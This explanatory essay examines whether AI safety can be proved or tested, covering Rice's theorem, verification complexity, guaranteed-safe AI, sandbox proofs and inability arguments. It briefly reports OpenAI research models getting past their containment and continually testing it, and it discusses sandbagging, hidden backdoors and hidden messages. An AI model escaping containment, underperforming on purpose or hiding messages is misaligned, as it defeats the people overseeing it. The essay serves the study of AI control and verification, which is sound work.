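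A contributor to the forum discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives about the simplest example there is, a program consisting only of "return 0", which provably stops. Here is a slightly more useful one:

> Run program P on the user's message for at most 1,000,000 steps.
> If P has output "yes" by then, print "yes".
> Otherwise, print "no".

This program always stops and can only print "yes" or "no", so it can't print instructions for making a pathogen. The proof requires no knowledge of P, which could be enormous or written by an adversary. Rice's theorem still rules out a checker that recognises every program with this property, but proving it for this program doesn't require one. The guarantee covers only what the program prints. Someone planning a poisoning could still learn a good deal by asking whether each step of the plan would work, if P contains the relevant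 knowledge.

Individual cases of an undecidable problem can also be solved through patient work. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can recognise them in general. In 2016, people believed that about 40 programs with five states would run forever, but could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case, using a proof assistant to check the result.

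Some individual programs are harmless but cannot be proved harmless by a given checker. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the mathematics that its checker relies on, and harm people if it finds one. If the mathematics is consistent, the program is harmless. But proving this within the same mathematics would also prove the mathematics consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A developer who wanted a certificate would have good reason to avoid building such a program.

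A checker can also leave some cases undecided. One commenter on the forum post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes an analyser that labels code secure, insecure for a stated reason, or uncertain. If the result is uncertain, the programmer should improve the code and resubmit it. This approach is consistent with Rice's theorem, but some harmless systems will not be certified. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a version of this for individual outputs. For any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation, some compliant behaviour is too complex to certify, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces it.

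A licensing regulator could work with a verifier that sometimes answers "uncertain", since the developer can simplify the system and try again. The verifier stops being useful only if it gives that answer for nearly every system worth building. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether this will happen, because the outcome depends on the systems and the tools.

### Building from parts that always stop

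Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of components and operations already proved to have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. Developers could build infinitely many such systems, each with the guarantee. The guaranteed safe AI research programme starts from a similar idea, as does much ordinary engineering. As a commenter on the forum post *design implement and verify* puts it, programmers develop software along with an understanding of why it works.

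The main property Melo and colleagues have in mind is halting. A layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. If a model always finishes, a second program, the "judge", can inspect each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless stock reply. The combined system never outputs anything the judge would reject, even if nobody understands the network.

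Agents are harder to verify because they run the model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues solve this with a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps. The counter doesn't help if the judge looks at one output at a time and the user spreads a dangerous plan over many innocent-looking answers. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also disguise a forbidden request as an acceptable one, let the model work on it, and translate the result back. They also leave open how to write the judge, which is most of the problem for pathogens.

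Gumbau Mezquita replies that requiring machines to be finite and to halt does not remove the difficulty. Exhaustive search may decide any one finite system, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a certificate that covers all of them, and a self-modifying AI might turn itself into any of them. This objection works against certifying every finite system, but Melo and colleagues want to certify only systems built from an approved list of parts, and that restriction excludes a machine that can turn itself into anything.

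His point about the computation required is harder to rebut, and Melo and colleagues largely concede it. Checking every input of *L* bits takes 2^*L* runs. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible values. That is more than 10^240, whereas the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

### When the barrier is cost

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) points out that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they read a limited amount of text at a time and calculate with limited precision. A long enough search would answer any precise question about their outputs. Whether this search is practical depends on how quickly it grows with the size of the model.

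Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. Once a checker fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse. But *n* units have up to 2^*n* on-off combinations, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 10^90 for three hundred. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. If someone has an input that violates a property, they can confirm the violation quickly, but no known method finds such an input quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

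*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) takes a different approach to the same difficulty. It turns a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables into an AI policy that behaves safely when the formula is true and harmfully when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* settings of its variables. Checking this is coNP-complete. A single counterexample would refute it, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm it for every formula.

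Yao extends the result to checkers that tolerate some errors, but only if the tolerance is below the policy's lowest possible nonzero error rate. With thirty variables and every setting equally likely, that rate is about one in a billion. A checker with a looser standard can test random cases instead. If a policy failed in one case in 1,000, it would pass 3,000 random cases in a row only about 5% of the time. Yao replies that society will demand failure rates of around one in a billion from very powerful systems, and that a capable system with the wrong goals would seek out the rare failures. The second reply also applies to misuse, since malicious users don't choose prompts at random.

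For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the known results are worse. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. They proved that determining whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential. Showing that a model lacks a harmful ability has much the same form, because it means showing that no prompt produces the harmful output.

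A small transformer can implement an enormous counter. For each number *n*, Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a transformer of modest size whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols. For *n* = 6, that is about 18 quintillion symbols. An inspector who tried every shorter input would wrongly conclude that the transformer accepts nothing.

Nobody could enter a text that long into a real model, so a cap on input length removes these extreme cases, but it leaves far too many inputs to try one by one. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode large counters, which may be easier to verify. They report substantial progress over the past decade on tools for verifying simpler, feed-forward networks, but say that transformers remain "largely out of reach".

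In Agarwal's trilemma, a checker can have any two of these properties but not all three: soundness (never certifying a bad system), completeness (never refusing a good one) and speed.

| The checker is | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Speed, which can be exponentially slow in the worst case | Exact solvers for small networks |
| Sound and fast | Certificates for some good systems, or for inputs outside a set region | Bound propagation |
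| Complete and fast | Protection against bad systems that score well | Benchmarks and reward scores |

Bound propagation runs ranges of numbers through a network instead of single values. If an input *x* lies between 0.5 and 1, then 2*x* must lie between 1 and 2, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. But the computed ranges can be too wide. For example, the same method puts *x* − *x* between −0.5 and 0.5, although the true value is always 0. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then applied this method to larger and larger parts of the square. It certified regions of up to 49% of the area and returned "inconclusive" for larger ones. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the method may have failed to certify some of the larger regions because they contained outputs below 0.5.

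Agarwal's proof that a sound and fast checker must refuse some good systems assumes the checker learns about a model only by trying inputs. Agarwal's example is a model that outputs 1 for any number above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and counts as safe if the threshold is at most 0.05. Two models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between those values, so a checker that tries no numbers in that range can't tell which model is safe. But a checker with access to the model's weights can read the threshold directly. The proof therefore applies to an outside auditor who can only send queries, and much less to one who has the weights.

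### What worst-case hardness means for one model

Complexity theorists measure how the computation needed to solve a problem grows across a family of cases, judged by the hardest ones. For one fixed model and one precisely stated property, the answer is a single yes or no, and none of these theorems implies that it is hard to find. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about alignment in general but grants that the worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He thinks they limit the prospects for a general procedure that works under open-ended conditions. Yao illustrates the gap between worst and typical cases with Quicksort, a sorting method that programmers use because it is usually fast, even though it can be very slow on unlucky inputs.

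The theorems also don't show that a given model will be easy to verify. A malicious developer could deliberately make one hard to verify, for example by hiding a backdoor behind a cryptographic key. With an honest developer, the more immediate obstacle is size. Agarwal considers exact solvers practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers, but a leading language model is vastly bigger. This limit comes from current tools and model designs, so better tools or models built to be checked could raise it.

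Yao's list of ways out of the trap includes limiting the expressive power of AI systems enough to keep verification feasible. This would limit capability in a sense, but expressive power is not the same as harmful ability, since a network small enough to verify could still contain a dangerous recipe and a huge one might not.

Optimists and pessimists in this debate mostly assume a precise definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a perfect definition for the sake of argument, and Melo and colleagues assume a judge that can apply one. The pathogen case still lacks such a definition, and unlimited computing time would not produce one.

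## Can a system or its surroundings be designed so that safety can be proved?

Some kinds of harm are easy to define. For example, an engineer can write an airport's boundary as a set of coordinates that a drone must not cross. Supporters of formal proof want developers to build AI systems around such definitions, so that a computer can check a proof of safety before the system acts. Engineers already do this for some software, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written proofs about 123 software libraries. The approach has had much less success with physical machines, and even some of its supporters don't recommend it for chatbots.

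### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that share three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which checks that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a certificate that others can check.

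Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument for the design is that testing alone can't give enough confidence in a very dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The researchers compare today's AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

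A certificate could also help outsiders who can't see a developer's internal work. A regulator or a rival state could run its own copy of the checker, and could argue about the specification without understanding the AI. Developers could reuse a good specification for later models, which would spread the work of writing it over several releases.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

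| Component | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data (0); a black-box simulator (1) | A machine-learned causal model, tested against human-made ones (2); causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law (4); no model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world (5) |
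| Specification (0–7) | None (0); human judges' intuitions (1); ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties (3); logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts (4); AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety (6); everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee (0); ad hoc tests (1); standard tests (2) | Randomised tests (3); automated searches for failures (4–5); searches that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | Known coverage after a finite time (8); a proven upper bound on the chance of failure (9); the same, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

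In their view, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A developer can mix levels within one system, for example by using a strict model of a machine's sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

### A drone and a fence

Suppose an AI flies a drone near a fence that the drone must never cross. Nobody understands the AI, so the engineers put a small program, a gatekeeper, between it and the motors. Ten times a second, the gatekeeper calculates whether the drone would still have room to stop if the AI spent the next tenth of a second accelerating towards the fence as hard as possible. The AI keeps control if there would be room, and otherwise the gatekeeper brakes.

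Let *d* be the distance to the fence in metres and *v* the drone's speed towards it in metres per second. The time between decisions, *τ*, is 0.1 seconds. The drone can gain speed at no more than *A* = 5 metres per second per second, and its brakes always slow it by at least *b* = 4. The AI keeps control if

*d* − (*vτ* + ½*Aτ*²) ≥ (*v* + *Aτ*)² / 2*b*.

The left side is the smallest distance that could remain after the next tenth of a second, and the right side is the longest distance the drone could then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, the drone could cover 1.025 metres in that time and reach 10.5 metres per second. It might then need another 13.8 metres to stop. The AI may therefore keep control at 20 metres from the fence, but at 14 metres the gatekeeper brakes, and the drone stops within 12.5 metres.

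The proof takes two steps. If the drone has room to stop now, it will still have room after the next tenth of a second, because either the AI's worst action leaves enough room or the gatekeeper is already braking. So a drone that starts with room to stop always has it, and never reaches the fence. The certificate then amounts to this: whatever commands the AI sends, the drone will not cross the fence, provided that

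- it starts with room to stop;
- it never speeds up or brakes outside the stated limits, whatever the wind;
- its sensors report the correct distance and speed;
- the gatekeeper makes each decision on time, and the motors obey it.

Like the earlier proof about a program that could print only "yes" or "no", this one holds regardless of what is inside the system. The AI could still be capable of flying over the fence, because the gatekeeper removes only the opportunity to do so.

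The numbers here are invented, but the design follows the "black-box simplex architecture" that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends. It needs predictions only a step or two ahead, because a simpler backup controller can always take over. The world model doesn't have to predict the wind, but it must set a correct limit on what the wind can do (a "sound overapproximation"). Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for every path a pedestrian might take, instead of predicting where they will walk.

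If the drone carries a heavy load, it might brake at only 3 metres per second per second. It would then need 16.7 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and would cross the fence even though the proof is correct. A runtime monitor, which compares the drone's behaviour with the model, might detect the weaker braking in time to land it. The certificate doesn't cover harm on the permitted side of the fence, such as flying into a person.

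Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for a faulty model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. An hour's flight has 36,000 steps, so a one-in-a-million chance of error per step gives about 96.5%, and a one-in-a-billion chance gives about 99.996%. Engineers have to estimate *ε* from measurement and judgment, because it can't be derived from the proof.

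### Holding against any intelligence

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect will eventually surpass the best humans. A sufficiently clever adversary could find weaknesses that every tester missed, and could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge. But however intelligent it was, it could not prove a false theorem or do something impossible.

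They would therefore build proof requirements into the equipment that an attacker needs. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the group would have to get past several barriers. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that the virus was safe for people. The chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof before operating.

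Programs for such hardware would carry their own proofs, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. An AI would learn how to do a task, and people or other AIs would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached.

The most persuasive part of the case for provable safety is that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The verifier for MetaMath, a formal system that can express all mainstream mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python code. People can let an untrusted AI write the code and the proof, as long as they keep control of the checker and the specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the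 model will have to try again.

Finding proofs also becomes much easier if the prover can divide the work. A proof with 40 yes-or-no choices has about 1.1 trillion candidates. If it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, the prover has only about 2.1 million to search in total.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires nothing less than proof. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AGI may find.

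This is reasonable for a precisely described finite machine, but it doesn't show that a system without a known proof is unsafe in practice. A proof may exist that nobody has found yet, or the violation may be out of the attacker's reach. For example, nobody can prove that an intruder will never open a lock that requires the right 256-bit key, since a lucky guess would work. But there are about 10^77 possible keys, and intelligence doesn't help an intruder who can only guess.

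A proof also rules out an act only if it rests on an accurate description of the machine. A clever adversary would look for a false assumption, such as one about the drone's braking power, rather than a flaw in the proof itself. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

### Do such proofs exist for physical systems?

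*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who argues that current uses of formal verification are much more modest. For the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, engineers obtained a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly. The guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even a software failure caused by a short circuit or a defective transistor. Dickson expects that guarantees for AI will likewise apply, at best, to simplified and uncertain versions of the world.

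The reply accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but points out that a model can be accurate without being exact. One of its examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the ball's contact with the bat's soft rubber. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As the reply admits, the approximation had no proven limit on its error, so the robot shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that it can support a certificate.

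Dickson also says supporters believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's language does suggest this, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, such as a 1% chance that a component will overheat. The proof still depends on the world model, but if that model is accurate, the probability can't exceed the limit, whereas an estimate could be too low.

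The two sides differ most over DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a machine's DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body.

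The difficulty of proving safety depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of prohibited sequences, which is an ordinary task for software, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a rule that is broader than a list and much narrower than "safe for humans". To infect someone, a virus has to enter a human cell. A verifier could check each pairing of a protein that the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether it could let the virus in. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect people. The verifier would have to model only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius.

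The rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, and the reply concedes that the wider system it describes is too hard for current technology. Still, the example is a good answer to the claim that a whole-body simulation is necessary. The rule covers only viral infection of people, so toxins and crop diseases would need separate rules.

Dickson raises another problem that a better specification would not solve. A proof describes a design, and a buyer cannot easily check that the machine matches it and has no manufacturing defects or secret back doors. The reply suggests using cryptography to tie the proof to a particular system, along with hardware that resists tampering. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered the proof, but the buyer still has to trust whoever built or inspected the hardware.

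### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. His main complaint about the guaranteed safe design is that it only replaces the problem of showing directly that the AI is safe with the problem of convincing people that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing the specific dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't happen. Supporters reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down for others to challenge.

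Moving the problem is worthwhile if the world model is simpler than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. The drone's gatekeeper needs three fixed numbers besides the distance and speed. An engineer can check them by timing the drone as it accelerates and brakes, which is far easier than understanding the network that flies it.

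With a chatbot, the world model is the harder part. To predict whether an answer about virology will lead to harm, the world model would have to include who is asking, what they already know and what they will do next. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends using it for electrical grids and supply chains instead. In the pathogen case, the chatbot's advice would therefore have no safety certificate, though a certified DNA machine might stop the user later.

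Hatfield-Dodds also considers the networks themselves too big for existing tools to verify. Simplifying the proof by treating numbers as exact doesn't help, because computers round them. A typical program that adds 1 to 10^16 and then subtracts 10^16 gets 0, while exact arithmetic gives 1. This is a serious objection to proving things about a model's weights, but it doesn't affect the drone's certificate, which treats the AI as a black box.

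Another proposal is to use AI only as a tool for writing verified software, and then rely on that software. Hatfield-Dodds supports this where it works, but he expects people to keep using machine learning for the tasks it does better. He also considers the arrangement unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by automating a loop in which the tool suggests the best next action and a robot carries it out.

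### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers.

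The programme's aims have since changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to select a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to software tools, and later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications.

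Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has also dropped the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper, like a filter, can't restrain someone who runs their own copy of the model without it.

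ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are secure. The projects' targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter from ARIA in June 2026, describes a plan to work in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep adjusting their goals.

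So far the programme has produced more groundwork than finished systems. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes, and is now working with companies on applications. ARIA is still building its main product, an open-source toolkit that groups of AI agents could use to produce and check proofs. Neither project has yet put an AI system to work under a certificate, which was the original goal. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the writing of proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully.

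### Proving the software around a model

ARIA's change of direction makes sense because a program already consists of symbols, so a proof about code needs a much simpler world model than a proof about a virus. An AI developer could use such proofs for the software around a model, such as the sandbox (the sealed environment where the model runs). The specification can be precise even if nobody can define harm. For example, it might require that no program inside the sandbox can write to memory outside it.

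The best-known verified system of this kind is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs separate). In 2009, its developers published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code did what the specification required. The work took about 20 person-years, or one working day for every two lines. Ammann recounts that in a later programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

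Few developers can spend 20 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code for use in other programs). The proofs average nearly 1.5 million lines per library, based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person could read them all, so confidence in the results depends on the program that checked the proofs.

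The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find a bug but can't show that none remain. Claude's proofs cover 239 of the entry points through which the tests feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program will exit normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code).

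The proofs succeed even though there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size. They help with containment because attackers often take over programs through memory errors. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to patch the code before it could complete the proof.

The 123 libraries have much weaker guarantees than seL4. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what its designers specified, whereas a library could satisfy Claude's theorems and still give wrong answers. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would pass unless an assertion caught it. The theorems also apply only to the chosen entry points, in single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip, a type that most phones and servers don't use. The figures therefore don't measure how much faster AI is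 than the seL4 team, but they do show that basic security proofs no longer need years of expert labour for each program.

These proofs apply to conventional code. They can make the software around a language model more secure, but they don't cover what the model has learned.

### What a verified container leaves open

A developer who proves that a model's sandbox lets nothing out except through one monitored channel still assumes that the processor and memory work as their designers described. Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting the hardware with sensors that detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately set off the sensors to disable the equipment.

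A configuration mistake can defeat a container even when the proof is correct. A verified firewall allows exactly the connections on its list of permitted addresses. If an engineer enters a whole network instead of a single machine, the firewall will permit every address on that network. An auditor therefore has to check the settings on the actual machine as well as the proof, and check the settings again whenever they change.

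The people who read the model's output are the hardest part of the system to cover with a proof. Someone has to receive the model's answers for it to be useful, and that person might follow bad advice or pass on a hidden message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with proofs that it is correct and that no other answer is correct. The model could then only give that answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information. Repeated questions could still reveal a good deal, and most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. In the pathogen case, the reader is the one who would cause the harm, and a container that worked perfectly would still give him the instructions.

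Developers have struggled with much simpler containment. At OpenAI in 2026, research models got past the isolation meant to hold them. In October the company announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) connects this decision with a series of incidents. The models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) lists the company's reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet infrastructure security.

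OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Cutting a connection is easier to verify than filtering one. An inspector can look for any remaining route to the internet, whereas a filter has to classify every message correctly. But the new rule applies to training, and compliance with it reveals little about what a model could do after release. Unless OpenAI removes the virology from its stored copy of the web, a model can learn as much about pathogens offline as it could online.

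## Can testing show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

A sealed sandbox doesn't remove the virology a model has already learned, so developers test for it. Testing can give good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model is a long way from having it. For example, a few experiments are enough to conclude that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, couldn't coach a novice through making a pathogen. The evidence gets weaker as models get closer to having the ability, and Anthropic no longer argues that its strongest models couldn't give a novice this help. A model that deliberately underperformed on tests would make its limits even harder to establish.

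### The inability argument

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues set out the claims that a developer has to support. In the pathogen case they are roughly these:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has listed the ways someone could use the model to make a pathogen if it had no safeguards.
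2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run, and which a model must be able to do if it is to help with any plan on the list.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has trained it to do them.
4. This extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will go on failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns from use or people modify it.
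6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to do harm.

Clymer and colleagues suggest, as one proxy task, scoring above 50% on a set of questions about developing biological weapons. A model that can't answer the questions presumably can't give good advice either. But failing a proxy task is evidence only that the model can't help with plans that depend on that task. An attacker with a textbook may need the model only when an experiment goes wrong, and the model could be useful then even with a mediocre score.

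Clymer and colleagues prefer to do the extra training by supervised fine-tuning, in which people do the tasks and the model learns to imitate them. If a model can't do a task after training on many worked examples, it probably can't do it in the way the examples show. It might still manage by another method. The examples might also have been too few or too similar, or the training run might have gone wrong. Clymer and colleagues say researchers don't yet understand well when this kind of training reliably reveals an ability.

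The weakest claim is that the red team can match real attackers. A developer can investigate most of the others by experimenting on the model, but this one depends on what outsiders can do, and some of them will use tools that don't exist yet. Clymer and colleagues worry particularly about scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it, for example, run code, check the result and try again. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. With better scaffolding from Project Naptime, a research project at Google, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts, without any retraining.

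A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to demonstrate a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails those too, an ordinary improvement in scaffolding probably won't make it dangerous. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch how a developer might document such a margin. Their sample case allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with more than a tenth of the compute used in pre-training. Once progress has used up this allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. This works for a model on the company's own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies if it can no longer show that the model is safe.

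Clymer and colleagues rate tests for dangerous capabilities as strong on practicality and on the confidence they could provide, but weak on how well they apply to more powerful systems. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. If it did, the conclusion of the inability argument would be false, however good the tests were.

### Abilities that testers haven't seen

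Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify two premises behind many safety cases. One is that a model probably can't do harm with an ability it hasn't shown in tests. The other is that testers will see precursors to dangerous abilities before the dangerous abilities themselves appear.

They reject the first premise because passing a test shows that a model has at least that much ability, while failing doesn't show that the ability is absent. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material that the user pastes into the conversation.

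Misuse is a partial exception to the difficulty of showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Malicious users can exploit only the abilities they can elicit, so testers don't need to find everything the model could ever do. They need to be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. They may well be, because a developer can give them a version of the model without safety training and let them fine-tune it. But this advantage depends on keeping the weights secret, and the argument is much more convincing for amateurs than for a government with its own specialists.

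The second premise matters because developers test only at intervals. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes that continuing until the next test is safe. Karnofsky's proposed buffer below the tripwire works this way. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between tests. The two could also appear together, for instance if a new elicitation method improved both.

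In biology, models passed written tests of knowledge while it was still unclear how much they could help a novice in a laboratory. The test results were an early warning, but they were little use for timing because nobody knew how soon the dangerous ability would follow.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of this clean record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes a clean record only 5% likely:

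(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. The rule says that if an event hasn't occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. If a model shows no dangerous behavior in 3,000 trials, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be zero, but the trials can't distinguish zero from, say, 1 in 10,000.

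A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a million harmful answers over a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean trials. The estimate of a million harmful answers is too high, though, if the testers were imitating attackers, because most users are not attackers. If one use in a million is a serious attempt to make a weapon, a billion uses include 1,000 such attempts, and the bound allows about one success, which may still be too many. Attackers can also keep trying. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

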